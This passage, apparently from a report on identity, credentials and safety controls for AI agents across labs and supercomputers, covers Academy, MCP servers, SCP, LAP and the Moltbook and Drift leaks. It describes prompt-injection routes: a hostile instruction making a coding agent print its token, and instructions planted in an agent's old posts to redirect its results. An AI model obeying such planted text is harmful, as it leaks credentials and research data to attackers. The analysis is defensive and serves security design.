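2. Academy registers the new agent with Globus Auth as an application with its own identity.
3. Academy creates a mailbox on the exchange and ties it to that identity.
4. The executor starts the agent and gives it a delegated token.
5. The agent trades the delegated token for a long-lived refresh token.
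6. The agent uses the refresh token to get access tokens, which it presents to the exchange.
7. The exchange asks Globus Auth whether the access token is valid and belongs to the owner of the mailbox. It remembers the answer for 60 seconds.

The exchange can therefore identify which agent is calling, and a valid login alone doesn't let another customer's agent collect the property agent's messages. The user can also cut off one agent without cancelling her own access.

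The fourth step is the weakest. Kamatar and colleagues assume that whoever launches the agent is trustworthy and that the launching mechanism is secure. Intruders with administrator rights on the supercomputer, such as those who broke into European centres in 2020, might copy the delegated token as the agent starts, or the refresh token later. A stolen refresh token could work until someone noticed the theft and revoked it, whereas a grid proxy certificate normally expired after 12 hours.

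Globus Auth can also carry a person's identity along a chain of services, which A2A can't do by itself. A service that receives a token can request a dependent token from Globus Auth to call the next service on the same user's behalf. The next service can then look up the user's identity through Globus Auth. The laboratory would learn that the twelve jobs were the chemist's, even though the request came from the company. This would require the chemist to consent when she first used the company's service, and both organisations to register with Globus Auth. Academy's own tokens identify agents to the exchange, so developers would have to arrange separately for the user's identity to be passed on.

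### The minute after a user revokes an agent

Suppose the chemist learns that someone has hijacked her agent, and she revokes its token. The refresh token and the access tokens derived from it become invalid, but the exchange goes on relying on its last check until the 60 seconds are up. Kamatar and colleagues measured an average of 34 milliseconds for a call from a workstation to an agent on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne, and back. An agent that waits for each reply before making its next call could therefore complete this many calls in a minute:

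60 / 0.034 ≈ 1,765

This is the longest possible gap, and it occurs only if the exchange checked the token just before the revocation. If the token is revoked at a random moment, the gap averages 30 seconds, or about 880 calls. The test calls also involved almost no work. An agent that consulted a language model for five seconds before each call could make only twelve calls a minute. But a hostile program doesn't have to wait for replies, and a single call might be enough to delete a folder.

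If the exchange cached each answer for only five seconds, the maximum would fall to about 150 calls, but the exchange would query Globus Auth up to twelve times as often. A minute is already short for OAuth, where a service that never rechecks a token may accept it for an hour. A bigger concern is that revocation, as Kamatar and colleagues describe it, ends the agent's access to the exchange but may leave the program running on the supercomputer, under the account that launched it, until somebody shuts it down.

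Permissions on the exchange control only whether an agent may communicate. The laboratory couldn't use them to let the property agent submit jobs while stopping it from cancelling other people's. Kamatar and colleagues planned finer controls, but neither the Department of Energy's reference card for Academy nor Agents4Science's Academy tutorial, *Stage 2*, describes any. *Stage 2* rates this kind of work on four of the department's supercomputers as mature and leaves policy enforcement to a later lesson. Both guides are short, so they may leave out finer controls that exist.

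### Six agents looking for carbon-capture materials

Kamatar and colleagues tried Academy on a search for metal-organic frameworks, porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide. They divided the work among six agents on three computing systems.

| Agent | Task | Where it ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generator | Proposes organic building blocks with a generative model | Aurora |
| Assembler | Joins them to metal clusters | Chameleon Cloud |
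| Validator | Simulates whether the material is stable | Aurora |
| Optimizer | Refines the structure | Polaris |
| Estimator | Calculates how much carbon dioxide it would adsorb | Chameleon Cloud |
| Database | Stores the results | Chameleon Cloud |

Polaris is another Argonne supercomputer, and Chameleon is a publicly funded cloud for computing research. The team used all three for practical reasons. It couldn't get the Optimizer's chemistry program to build on Aurora. But one Aurora node validated 10.73 materials a minute, compared with 4.34 on Polaris, and a Chameleon node made 6.81 adsorption estimates a minute, compared with 1.85.

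The run also shows why agents on supercomputers need to tolerate interruptions. The Optimizer's jobs on Polaris had a 60-minute limit, and the machine stopped them with calculations unfinished. The agent requested new jobs and restarted those calculations while the other five agents continued. An earlier version of the search ran as one large job on Polaris and left the graphics processors idle whenever a stage needed only ordinary processors. The speeds of the two runs can't be compared fairly because the Academy run included time in queues and used different machines.

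The run was a weak test of security, because one team wrote and launched all six agents and both supercomputers belong to the same laboratory. No agent had to decide whether to trust an agent from another organisation. Language models didn't direct the run either. When the team let them choose and configure simulations, they sometimes set up programs that ran without errors but gave wrong results, and connecting the agents by hand was more reliable. Newer models may do better than the ones in those trials, which date from 2025 or earlier, but a wrong answer without an error message would still be hard for the chemist's planner to catch.

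Some of these agents ran on login nodes, the shared machines on which users prepare their jobs. *Diamond Agent* (2026) reports that some computing centres now limit AI agents there. It describes a service that reaches four supercomputers through Globus Compute connections that users have authorised, so they don't have to run a separate agent on each machine. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), coding agents help researchers write workflows inside a science gateway, a website through which a research community shares computers. The gateway handles logins and permissions.

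### MCP servers in front of research facilities

Laboratories can also keep their existing services unchanged and add an MCP server that translates an agent's requests. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025) describes servers built this way for Globus's file-transfer, computing and search services, and for the status pages of two supercomputer centres. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Desktop, running Claude Sonnet 4.

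In one test, the agent had to work out how certain bacterial proteins evolved. It checked that Polaris and Perlmutter were available, downloaded and aligned the protein sequences on Polaris, copied the data to Perlmutter, and built evolutionary trees on both. Perlmutter is at NERSC, a computing centre in Berkeley, so this task did pass between two laboratories. Another test was close to the chemist's problem. The agent wrote and ran code on Polaris to calculate the energy gap between two electron orbitals for six battery solvents. This gap is a guide to electrochemical stability. The results were consistent with published values.

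Pan and colleagues found that logins were harder than the translation. A hosted MCP server would have had to receive users' tokens safely, renew them and request extra scopes as each task developed. The team avoided this by running the servers in the user's own computing environment, where the user controls the login and the software requests more scopes when it needs them. This suits one person whose agent uses several facilities, but not a chain of organisations, because the company's property agent would need a way to reach a server on the chemist's computer. The team still listed hosting such servers for several institutions as an open problem.

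Local servers also make the user's machine more valuable to a thief. For example, the Globus command-line program keeps its tokens in a file in the user's home directory, according to the Department of Energy's *GLOBUS TOOLS* (2026). The attackers of 2020 collected files of this kind. The command "globus logout" revokes all the program's tokens, but the user has to realise that she needs to run it.

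What a thief could do with a Globus Compute token depends on how the laboratory has set up the service. In the solvent test, the agent wrote its own Python functions and ran them on Polaris. That freedom made it useful, but anyone who can run any function can do almost anything the user's account can do there. The Department of Energy's *Supporting Infrastructure for Agentic Frameworks* recommends using Globus Compute to run approved functions, and advises teams to add an agent only when it must decide what to transfer, run or monitor. Much like KIT's command keys, a list of approved functions would limit the property agent to the stability calculation, but the agent then could not write a new calculation for an unusual molecule.

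The agents were good at repairing some of their own errors. When a transfer failed because of a wrong file path, the agent read the error message and tried again with the correct path. But agents also repeated mistakes within a session, left tasks unfinished and drew different charts for similar requests. For a test on copper structures, the paper reports a batch of 49, but the agent's summary in an appendix gives 50. The two numbers may come from different runs.

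### The Genesis Mission and the American Science Cloud

The White House launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, data, AI models and automated laboratories. The Department of Energy runs the mission, whose shared computing platform is the American Science Cloud. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the department showed a recorded demonstration of the platform at an event in Washington on 22 July 2026. The department also announced awards there to 278 teams representing 342 institutions, all of which are to get access to the platform.

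The platform's builders considered single sign-on one of the main problems to solve. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) says that in May, users logged in through Globus and had to be on an approved list, and only the department's laboratories could take part. Users could already submit jobs remotely to supercomputers at Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* describes a newer system that accepts existing accounts from several laboratories and computing centres, but does not list university accounts. The chemist would have to apply for a separate account with a new password of at least 16 characters, even though Globus Auth may already accept her university login.

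The platform awards computing time and model access to projects, not individuals. The scientist who leads a project, or a deputy, approves each new member, who can then use the project's resources. The only roles are leader, deputy and member, with none for agents, so an agent presumably works with the credentials of the person who set it up. If the planner used the chemist's credentials, the project's records might not distinguish its requests from the chemist's.

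Agents reach language models through the Model Access Gateway, a single web address where the platform offers models from several suppliers. A scientist gets an account, asks for access to the gateway, generates a personal access token and stores it in an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start. The Department of Energy's *Claude Code Setup Reference Card* (2026) shows how to connect Anthropic's coding agent this way, and the Academy card gives similar instructions for Academy agents.

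This arrangement keeps the model suppliers' keys out of thousands of scripts, and lets the platform's staff set quotas, change a model or cut off a user in one place. But the personal token is still a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it, and programs that an agent starts normally inherit its environment variables. A hostile instruction could therefore get a coding agent to print the token. Whoever received it could use up the project's allowance, and might also be able to use the MCP servers available through the gateway.

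The platform does less for agents than the demonstration suggested. *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, the American Science Cloud's page about the gateway, describes agent workflows as planned and not yet active, although the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists coordinating agents among the gateway's functions. For now, a team can get its models from the platform but needs other software to run and connect its agents.

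### From a greenhouse to the Frontier supercomputer

A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has done so with Academy. The laboratory's automated greenhouse can photograph up to 10,400 plants over several weeks, and its Frontier supercomputer measures the plants from the images. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day study of how plants respond to nickel. Biologists asked an agent on the Genesis platform questions, and it answered most of them from measurements that Frontier had already published to a shared database. The answers took seconds or minutes and replaced about twelve hours of manual analysis.

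If the database couldn't answer a question, the platform agent wrote a plan for new calculations and asked the biologist to confirm it. It then sent the plan to an Academy agent on a Frontier login node, and that agent ran the jobs. The messages went through an Oak Ridge service that requires a token from each agent. Each agent opens its own connection to the service, so neither site has to accept new incoming connections. The team replaced Academy's exchange with this service without changing the agents' code, and the laboratory's own security rules governed the messages.

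This division of labour is good for security. The agent that talks to people and consults a language model doesn't need an account on Frontier, and the agent on Frontier receives a plan that names plants, images and types of measurement. A misled platform agent could request the wrong calculations, but a person would have to approve them first. The platform is less strict internally, because its services share one trust boundary and an agent there doesn't need separate credentials for the model catalogue, the gateway and the database. This is convenient for developers, but it could let someone who hijacked one service reach the others.

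The team used a program called Flowcept to record the agents' decisions, their exchanges with language models, the code they ran and the jobs on Frontier. The records form one history, so a biologist can trace a result back through both agents. This was easier to arrange than it would be in the chemist's case, because one laboratory runs both the greenhouse and Frontier and could choose a single recording system. Rosendo and colleagues say the Genesis platform itself doesn't yet provide secure messaging between facilities or a place to run agents on supercomputers. They consider these omissions deliberate, because each facility has its own security policy.

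### A community scorecard

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider view of progress on such systems. In 2025 AISLE, the authors' research network, set 14 goals for connecting automated laboratories. When it assessed them in July 2026, it rated none as achieved, six as partly achieved and seven as open. It "reframed" the remaining goal, standard interfaces for agents, and added four new ones. The paper's authors include Ian Foster and Kyle Chard, who helped to build both Academy and Globus Auth, so the low ratings come partly from people who develop such systems.

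| Goal | Status | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard agent interfaces across vendors | Reframed | First year |
| Complete workflows across institutions | Partial | Second year |
| Networks in which agents discover one another | Partial | Second year |
| Zero-trust coordination in under a second | Open | Second year |
| Agent identity and governance across institutions | New | Second year |

Agent interfaces are among the areas that have advanced furthest. The network rewrote its original goal, which named particular transport protocols, after MCP and A2A became the common choices. Discovery has also progressed. One of Pan and colleagues' MCP servers searches a large collection of biology tools and adds the matching ones to the agent's list during a task. But Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite national-security guidance that a compromised component can do more damage if agents discover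 tools without verifying them.

Zero trust means checking every request instead of trusting a machine because of its location or past behaviour. Academy falls short of this because it assumes the launcher can be trusted and gives every agent on the exchange the same permissions. Speed is no longer the main obstacle, since Academy's calls took 34 milliseconds.

The roadmap calls identity and delegated authority the most-cited obstacle to connecting agents across facilities, because an agent has to act for a scientist at several institutions without holding broad, long-lived credentials. It cites only Pan and colleagues, but Academy's refresh tokens and the Genesis platform's personal access tokens also illustrate the problem. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest signed, single-use permissions that a server issues on demand. Some commercial systems already work this way. At the national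 laboratory, the property agent would get permission to submit its twelve jobs, and once they were in the queue it would hold no permission that an attacker could use. The laboratory's login system would have to issue a new permission for every call, and the laboratory and the company would still have to agree who is liable if the agent misuses one.

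## Science Context Protocol and LAP: agents that run laboratory experiments

So far the chemist's agents have only exchanged data and run calculations. If an automated laboratory at another university offered to make the ten solvents and test them in small battery cells, her planner would be directing robots, pumps and heaters in a building that nobody from her group can enter.

A supercomputer centre can cancel a faulty job and run it again, but a laboratory often can't undo a mistake. If a robot adds the wrong reagent to the only vial of a new compound, the compound is lost, and making more could take weeks. An overheated solvent could catch fire and injure someone. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark of how safely AI models plan laboratory work, describes laboratory hazards as frequent, often hard to see (clear glassware, for example) and typically irreversible.

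Lost connections are also more serious when agents run physical experiments. A calculation can continue without the planner, but if the connection drops while a solvent is heating, the laboratory needs its own way to turn off the heat. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2025), in *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories*, warn that communication failures between agents can lead to conflicts over equipment, departures from the planned procedure or safety hazards.

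Two published designs approach these problems differently. The Science Context Protocol (SCP) sends every request through a central hub, while the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) lets an agent communicate directly with each instrument.

### What SCP adds to MCP

Shanghai AI Laboratory released SCP as open-source software in December 2025. MCP treats each call to a tool separately, so it has no way to express that heating a sample and then measuring it belong to the same experiment. Jiang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *SCP*, list four additions:

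- a record of each experiment, with its goal, settings and data
- a central hub that keeps a directory of tools, datasets, agents and instruments, and controls who may use them
- automatic planning of experiments with many steps
- standard drivers for laboratory equipment, so that an agent can give the same command to machines from different manufacturers

Each participating laboratory runs an SCP server, which connects its instruments and software to the hub. Researchers and their agents also connect to the hub, which passes their requests to the right server.

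In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to check that a gene is disabled. The test uses PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Under SCP's general procedure, the experiment would go as follows.

1. **Request.** The researcher asks the hub to design and run the test. The hub opens a record with a unique identifier. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Scientific Intelligence Context Protocol (SCP)*, an early guide to the software, lists the other fields, which include the user, the organisation, the priority, and whether the experiment is computational, physical or both.
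2. **Plan.** AI models in the hub break the goal into tasks, check which tools are available and which the researcher may use, and offer three plans with estimates of time, cost and risk. A specialised server called Thoth writes the detailed procedure, including reagents, quantities and timing.
3. **Approval.** The researcher chooses a plan or edits one.
4. **Execution.** Another server, Thoth-OP, splits the procedure into single operations, such as moving a set volume of liquid. The hub sends these to the instruments in order and receives results and sensor readings as they arrive.
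5. **Archive.** The hub stores the plan and the results, so that others can see what happened or repeat the experiment.

The approval step is less strictly required than the list suggests. Jiang and colleagues' account of the PCR test mentions no approval between the written procedure and the instruments. In another example, where SCP converts a PDF of a laboratory method into robot commands, they call review of the converted method optional in one sentence but list confirmation as a normal step in another.

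In the PDF example, an attacker could also have written a hostile line into the document. Thoth-OP compares every setting with the instruments' safety limits, so it should reject a temperature that the heater can't safely reach. It would be less likely to catch a harmful choice of reagent in an ordinary quantity.

### How the shared plan binds the participants

The plan is a JSON file with an entry for each operation. Each entry names the tool, its settings, the expected output and the steps that must finish first. For one of the chemist's solvents, an entry might specify a heater set to 60°C for ten minutes, to start only after a robot has filled the vial. The planner, the hub and the heater's server would all use that entry, so none of them would have to interpret a vague instruction such as "warm gently".

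Jiang and colleagues call this file a contract. It lets the hub compare what happened with what the researcher chose. If a sensor reading doesn't match, the hub can issue a warning, pause or abort the later steps, and undo earlier ones "when safe to do so". The hub can reverse some laboratory steps, such as moving a vial, but not others, such as mixing two liquids.

The contract works when the parties are honest. The hub keeps both the official copy of the plan and the log of what happened, and Jiang and colleagues don't describe a digital signature on the plan, so an intruder who controlled the hub could alter both records. A dishonest laboratory could also send false sensor readings, since the hub receives information about the instruments only through the laboratory's own server.

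### What the hub checks, and what the authors tested

The hub uses OAuth 2.1 to log users in. Every request from a user's software carries the user's credentials and the experiment's identifier, which the hub uses to determine what the user may do and to record who did it. Permissions can apply to a person, a role or a group, and they determine which tools the user can see. Each laboratory's server can add its own access rules.

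Unlike in A2A, the chemist's name would stay attached to the experiment however many servers took part in it.

The evidence for these features is thin.

| Claim | Support in the SCP paper |
| --- | --- |
| The platform offers more than 1,600 tools | A list of servers and tools |
| SCP can combine tools in one workflow | A worked example that narrows 50 possible drug molecules to two, with the results of the main filtering steps |
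| SCP can run physical experiments | Three described examples, with no measurements of success |
| The hub enforces permissions for each experiment and keeps an audit trail | A description, with no security tests |
| SCP reduces integration work and improves reproducibility | Arguments, with no measured comparison |

The Decoder's *Science Context Protocol aims to let AI agents collaborate across labs* also expresses doubt that the examples show how well SCP works in practice. Only about 120 of the platform's 1,600 tools (7.7%) carry out laboratory operations. Most of the others are for calculations or databases.

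A later guide from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also called *SCP*, describes a larger set of more than 2,200 tools and adds 206 ready-made procedures, which the developers say they tested against running servers. To use one, a researcher generates an API key on each server's page and puts it in the code. The design specifies OAuth, but many users may therefore be relying on keys that work for anyone who copies them.

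### The case for and against a central hub

With a hub, the laboratories have one place to set policy and one log to search after an accident. If an unauthorised person gains control of the chemist's account, the hub's staff can cut it off from every laboratory at once. A hub can also detect problems that no single instrument could. SCP's hub is supposed to warn when several experiments need the same machine or when a plan would exceed its budget.

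But every laboratory depends on the hub. If the hub fails, nobody can start an experiment through it. Its operator can read every plan, including the unpublished solvents in the chemist's plan, much as the operator of Academy's exchange may be able to read agents' messages. An intruder who took control of the hub might be able to send commands to every connected laboratory. Shared platforms such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and Drift, a chatbot for sales teams, have leaked credentials before.

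A laboratory could limit this risk by having its own server make the final decision. SCP allows local rules, but the paper says only that the hub sends each server the settings and the experiment's record. It doesn't explain how the server could verify independently that the chemist made the request. If the server has to rely on the hub to confirm this, its local rules would stop an ordinary user but not someone impersonating the chemist from inside the hub.

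Laboratories can run their own hubs so that they do not have to trust Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the later guide recommends using its managed hub. One practical reason to do so is that a private hub starts with an empty directory, and a shared directory is more useful when more laboratories are in it. The case for a hub is therefore strongest within one institution, which already trusts its own computing staff, and weaker between universities in different countries.

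### How an agent gains control of an instrument in LAP

Zhu and colleagues at Shiyanjia Lab published version 0.1 of LAP in June 2026. LAP follows A2A's approach and gives each instrument its own agent, which translates requests into the machine's commands. To have one of the solvents tested, the planner would take these steps.

1. It searches a registry for a suitable instrument. The registry points it to a laboratory but can't operate anything there.
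2. It asks the laboratory's coordinator, a program that oversees all the instruments, for a credential that covers certain operations for a limited time.
3. It reads the instrument's signed card, which lists the available operations, their physical limits and safety classes, and the latest calibration.
4. It reserves the instrument. The reservation, or lease, gives the planner exclusive use and can include a spending cap. The planner has to keep renewing it, so a planner that crashes can't block the machine for long.
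5. It describes the test in words or sends exact settings. If it uses words, the instrument agent replies with proposed settings, which the planner must confirm.
6. The instrument agent checks the lease, the settings and the calibration, runs the test, and returns a signed result with units and a margin of error.

The confirmation step stops a language model's free text from reaching the hardware. If the model misreads "a fine scan", the mistake appears as a number that the planner can inspect before anything moves. But a hostile message could mislead the planner into confirming a harmful setting, so LAP applies the same checks whether the settings came from a model or a person.

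A signed result shows which laboratory vouches for a measurement, but the measurement can still be wrong. Even honest automated results can need correcting, as those from Berkeley's A-Lab did. Jiang and colleagues say the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, while Zhu and colleagues give 36 out of 57. The lower figures seem to reflect a correction, described in a 2026 roadmap by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, that withdrew claims of novelty and removed a compound that had leaked from the training data.

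### Safety classes and single-use approvals

LAP sorts operations into four classes.

| Class | Operations | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S0 | Emergency stop and abort | Always allowed |
| S1 | Routine, reversible and not hazardous | No special approval |
| S2 | Costly, hard to reverse, or using up an irreplaceable sample | Approval of that operation, or a standing permission |
| S3 | Hazardous, such as lasers, high pressure or robots near people | Approval signed by a human safety authority, and confirmation that safety interlocks are engaged |

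Suppose one of the chemist's tests requires heating a solvent under pressure, which would put it in class S3. The instrument agent pauses the task and requests authorisation. A safety officer at the laboratory sees the temperature, pressure and hazard, and signs a token for that task.

The token contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the settings, the instrument or the type of operation changes. If the officer approves 60°C and the planner then asks for 160°C, the fingerprints don't match and the instrument agent refuses. Each token also works only once. A thief who copied one could at most trigger the test that the officer had already approved. An ordinary OAuth token with the scope "submit jobs" is much less restrictive.

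Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these tokens have limits. A safety officer may sign without reading, especially after dozens of requests. Someone who takes over an instrument agent can ignore the tokens altogether, so Zhu and colleagues treat physical interlocks, such as a switch that cuts the power when a door opens, as the last line of defence.

A laboratory might also put a dangerous operation in too low a class, by mistake or to avoid paperwork. Zhu and colleagues want the research community to agree on a minimum class for each kind of operation. Choosing a class takes a lot of judgement. For example, their own sample card for an X-ray instrument labels a scan S1 and reversible, but also lists it as consuming the sample.

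Steps that are safe on their own can be dangerous in sequence. For example, a robot might make a compound that reacts with air, then pass it to an instrument that measures samples in the open. LAP makes the laboratory's coordinator, which can check the whole sequence, responsible for catching such hazards. A laboratory that lets agents contact a single instrument without going through a coordinator doesn't get this protection. So LAP needs a central program too, but each laboratory runs its own.

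The safety class and spending cap do not show whether an experiment makes chemical sense. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a way to turn a laboratory's written rules into software that monitors a robot's actions. In its example, a rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, because the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas. The software stops the robot before it makes a transfer that would mix the two.

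### A test on a real instrument in Toronto

LAP had no working implementation when Zhu and colleagues published it, so there are no results. They planned to begin with a simulated X-ray instrument on a laptop. The best evidence on similar safeguards comes from Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. They used neither protocol but built comparable checks around an instrument at the University of Toronto.

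The instrument separates a liquid mixture and identifies its components by mass. People prepared 28 small reactions to find out which of six oxidants produced the largest amount of a certain dye. An agent then chose the order of the measurements, submitted them and interpreted the results. Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve limits on the method, the number of injections and the samples it could use, and separately switch on its permission to act.

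The agent made 465 tool calls in the main project, and the software refused or postponed 12 of them:

- three repeated an identical call
- three concerned samples that were already in the queue
- two tried to set up a campaign that already existed
- two came while another session was using the instrument
- one came when the queue was full
- one came before the researcher had given the agent permission to act

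At one point the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. It correctly identified the best oxidant and flagged two samples that had probably failed to transfer.

These refusals show that simple checks can catch ordinary mistakes, but they provide little evidence about attacks, because nobody tried to mislead the agent or steal its access. Software on the laboratory's server enforced the approved limits and the emergency stop, while a separate program on the instrument's own computer checked the method, the queue and whether the machine was free. A misled model couldn't bypass either set of checks, but an intruder who controlled the server could probably exceed the injection limit.

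The limits were also easy to change. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database, bypassing the approval step. A signature covering the limits, like the one on LAP's tokens, would have made the change detectable.

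Liu and colleagues later replayed the data with different limits on the number of injections. When the limit was eight or more, the agent always found the best reaction, usually measuring it around the seventh injection. When it was allowed all 28, it worked through the samples in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st. Only one run used that setting, but the result suggests that a tight limit can save material as well as contain a misbehaving agent.

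### Who may stop an experiment, and who answers for it

| | SCP | LAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts an instrument | The hub, through the laboratory's server | The instrument's own agent, at the planner's request |
| What a person approves | A plan for the whole experiment | Each hazardous operation, with its exact settings |
| Who may stop it | The hub, automatically or when the researcher intervenes | The laboratory's operator, or any agent with current access to the instrument |
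| Where the evidence is | The hub's log | Signed records from the planner, the safety officer and the instrument |

Jiang and colleagues describe how the hub pauses and terminates experiments but don't mention an emergency stop that works without the hub. If the chemist's connection to the hub failed, she would have to telephone the laboratory to stop an experiment.

LAP lets an agent either cancel its task, which gives the instrument time to finish safely, or order an emergency stop, which halts the instrument at once. The instrument must obey an emergency stop from anyone with a valid lease or credential, even if the credential doesn't include permission to stop it. Zhu and colleagues chose this so that a missing permission could never keep a dangerous machine running. However, a rival group with its own credential for the same instrument could halt the chemist's test and ruin her sample.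 The stop would leave a record of who ordered it, which might deter a rival but not someone using a stolen credential. Liu and colleagues also built an emergency stop, but they didn't test it.

Neither protocol determines who is legally responsible for an accident. Suppose a vial bursts at a temperature that the planner requested, that was within the limits on the instrument's card, and that the safety officer approved. LAP's signatures would help an investigator establish those facts, and SCP's log might do the same if the investigator trusted the hub. The universities would still need a contract to settle who pays. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that questions of liability and intellectual property arise as soon as an agent at one institution operates an instrument at another.

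### Adoption outside the authors' laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-Discovery platform uses SCP. Outside groups can add their servers to the platform, but neither the paper nor the later guide names a laboratory that has done so. The first 24 servers in the paper's list all have addresses on the platform's domain. Zhu and colleagues name no laboratory that uses LAP, and acknowledge that the protocol still needs a shared vocabulary for instruments and someone to run a trusted registry.

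Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a newer competitor, has made more progress with outside laboratories. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia research campus in Virginia and opened a research preview on 27 August 2026. iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic Lets AI Agents Run Lab Robots With a New Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a standard driver for each machine and a file that specifies what an agent can measure and change and which safety limits apply. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* lists pilots involving the quantum-computing company QuEra, the drug company Genentech and Carnegie Mellon University.

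According to noze, the agent in all four published pilots wrote a fixed script that then ran without it. The chemist's partner laboratory could read such a script before any robot moved, and a hostile message that reached the agent later couldn't change it. But the script couldn't adapt if the third solvent turned cloudy, unless its author had planned for that.

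## Moltbook and Salesloft Drift: credentials leaked from shared platforms

A central hub like the Science Context Protocol's may also hold credentials for the systems behind it, and an intruder could take them all at once. Two platforms outside science have lost many credentials at once. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, left its entire database open to the public in January 2026. In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, the sales chatbot, to copy data from its customers' accounts.

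### The open database behind Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents would post. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free assistant that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and files. Moltbook gave each new agent an API key to post with, as Kirk (2026) explains in *Agents run amok*, an article for the identity company Okta.

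Schlicht said publicly that he had an idea for the design and that AI wrote all the code. The security company Wiz examined the site within days of its launch and described its findings in *Hacking Moltbook*.

Moltbook stored its data on Supabase, a database hosting service. Supabase lets a website send a key to every visitor's browser, where anyone can read it in the page's code. This is safe if the developers also turn on row-level security, which sets rules about which rows of each table a visitor may read or change. For example, one rule might let everyone read public posts, and another might let owners see only their own email addresses. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the public key could access every table.

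The researchers found the key within minutes. They used it to request the names and API keys of three agents, and the database returned them. With the rules in place, it would have returned an empty list or an error. They then guessed at the names of other tables, and the error messages hinted at the real ones. About 4.75 million records were exposed in total.

| Exposed data | Amount | What a stranger could do with it |
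| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' API keys | About 1.5 million | Post and send messages as any agent |
| Claim tokens and verification codes | One of each per agent | Take over agents whose owners hadn't finished registering them |
| Email addresses | About 35,000 | Send the owners convincing fake messages |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Read them, and use any credentials in them |

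The email figures are not quite consistent. Wiz counted 29,631 addresses on a waiting list for a future product, and a separate table of more than 17,000 owners. The discrepancy may be because many owners left the email field empty.

Some of the private conversations contained plain-text keys for OpenAI's services. Anyone who copied a key could use it at OpenAI, so Moltbook's mistake also put OpenAI accounts at risk.

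### Why write access mattered as much

An outsider could also change the data. Wiz tested this by altering a post's title without using any agent's API key. An attacker could have done the same to any post, including popular ones that thousands of agents would read.

This was more dangerous on Moltbook than vandalism on a site for people, because hostile text can steer an agent that reads it. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that many of the readers were OpenClaw agents with access to their owners' files, passwords and online services.

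The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly, who found the open database independently, described a less obvious attack in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*. An attacker could insert instructions into an agent's old posts. When the agent next read its history, it would treat those instructions as its own. If the chemist's planner kept its notes on a shared platform, an intruder could add a line telling it to send all future results to a new address, and the planner would have less reason to reject that line than a message from a stranger.

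Wiz doesn't say whether anyone had changed posts before its researchers found the vulnerability. But two parties found it within days of the launch, so others could have too.

### Three hours of repairs

Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January. The repairs went as follows, in universal time:

- 22:06: Wiz reports the missing rules.
- 23:29: Moltbook closes the tables of agents and owners.
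- 00:13: It closes the private messages, votes and notifications.
- 00:31: Wiz finds that it can still change posts.
- 00:44: Moltbook blocks changes.
- 00:50: Wiz finds more open tables, including the waiting list.
- 01:00: Moltbook closes those as well.

The repairs were quick, but each covered only what the researchers had found so far. Outsiders could still rewrite posts for 75 minutes after the first fix. In Barry (2026), *Moltbook's AI Agent Internet Falls Apart Over Simple Security Flaw*, Collin Spears of the security company Black Duck says two database commands would have prevented the whole incident. The four rounds of repairs suggest it would have taken a few more commands, though still very little work.

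Closing the tables didn't cancel any keys that someone had already copied. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that replacing the keys would lock out every agent unless Moltbook had another way to reach the owners, and he assumed Moltbook hadn't replaced them. But Barry reports that Moltbook went offline and reset all the keys, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) dates the restart to 3 February. Both accounts could be right, since O'Reilly was guessing after Schlicht had stopped answering him.

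### The 17,000 people behind the agents

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook set no limit on how many agents one person could register. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) mentions a demonstration in which a single agent registered hundreds of thousands of accounts. Moltbook also did not check that an agent was a program, so people could post as agents with an ordinary web request.

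The number of agents on a platform is therefore a poor guide to how many independent people or organisations are behind them. If a research platform let agents vote on whether a prediction was sound, one person with a thousand agents could outvote every university on it.

### How thieves took Drift's tokens

Drift is a chatbot owned by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. It talks to visitors on a customer's website and passes promising leads to Salesforce, where many companies keep records of customers, sales and support requests. To do this at any hour, Drift stored OAuth tokens for each customer's Salesforce account. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that customers had in effect extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, although most probably thought of Drift as just another approved app.

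Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, and Google's own report give this sequence:

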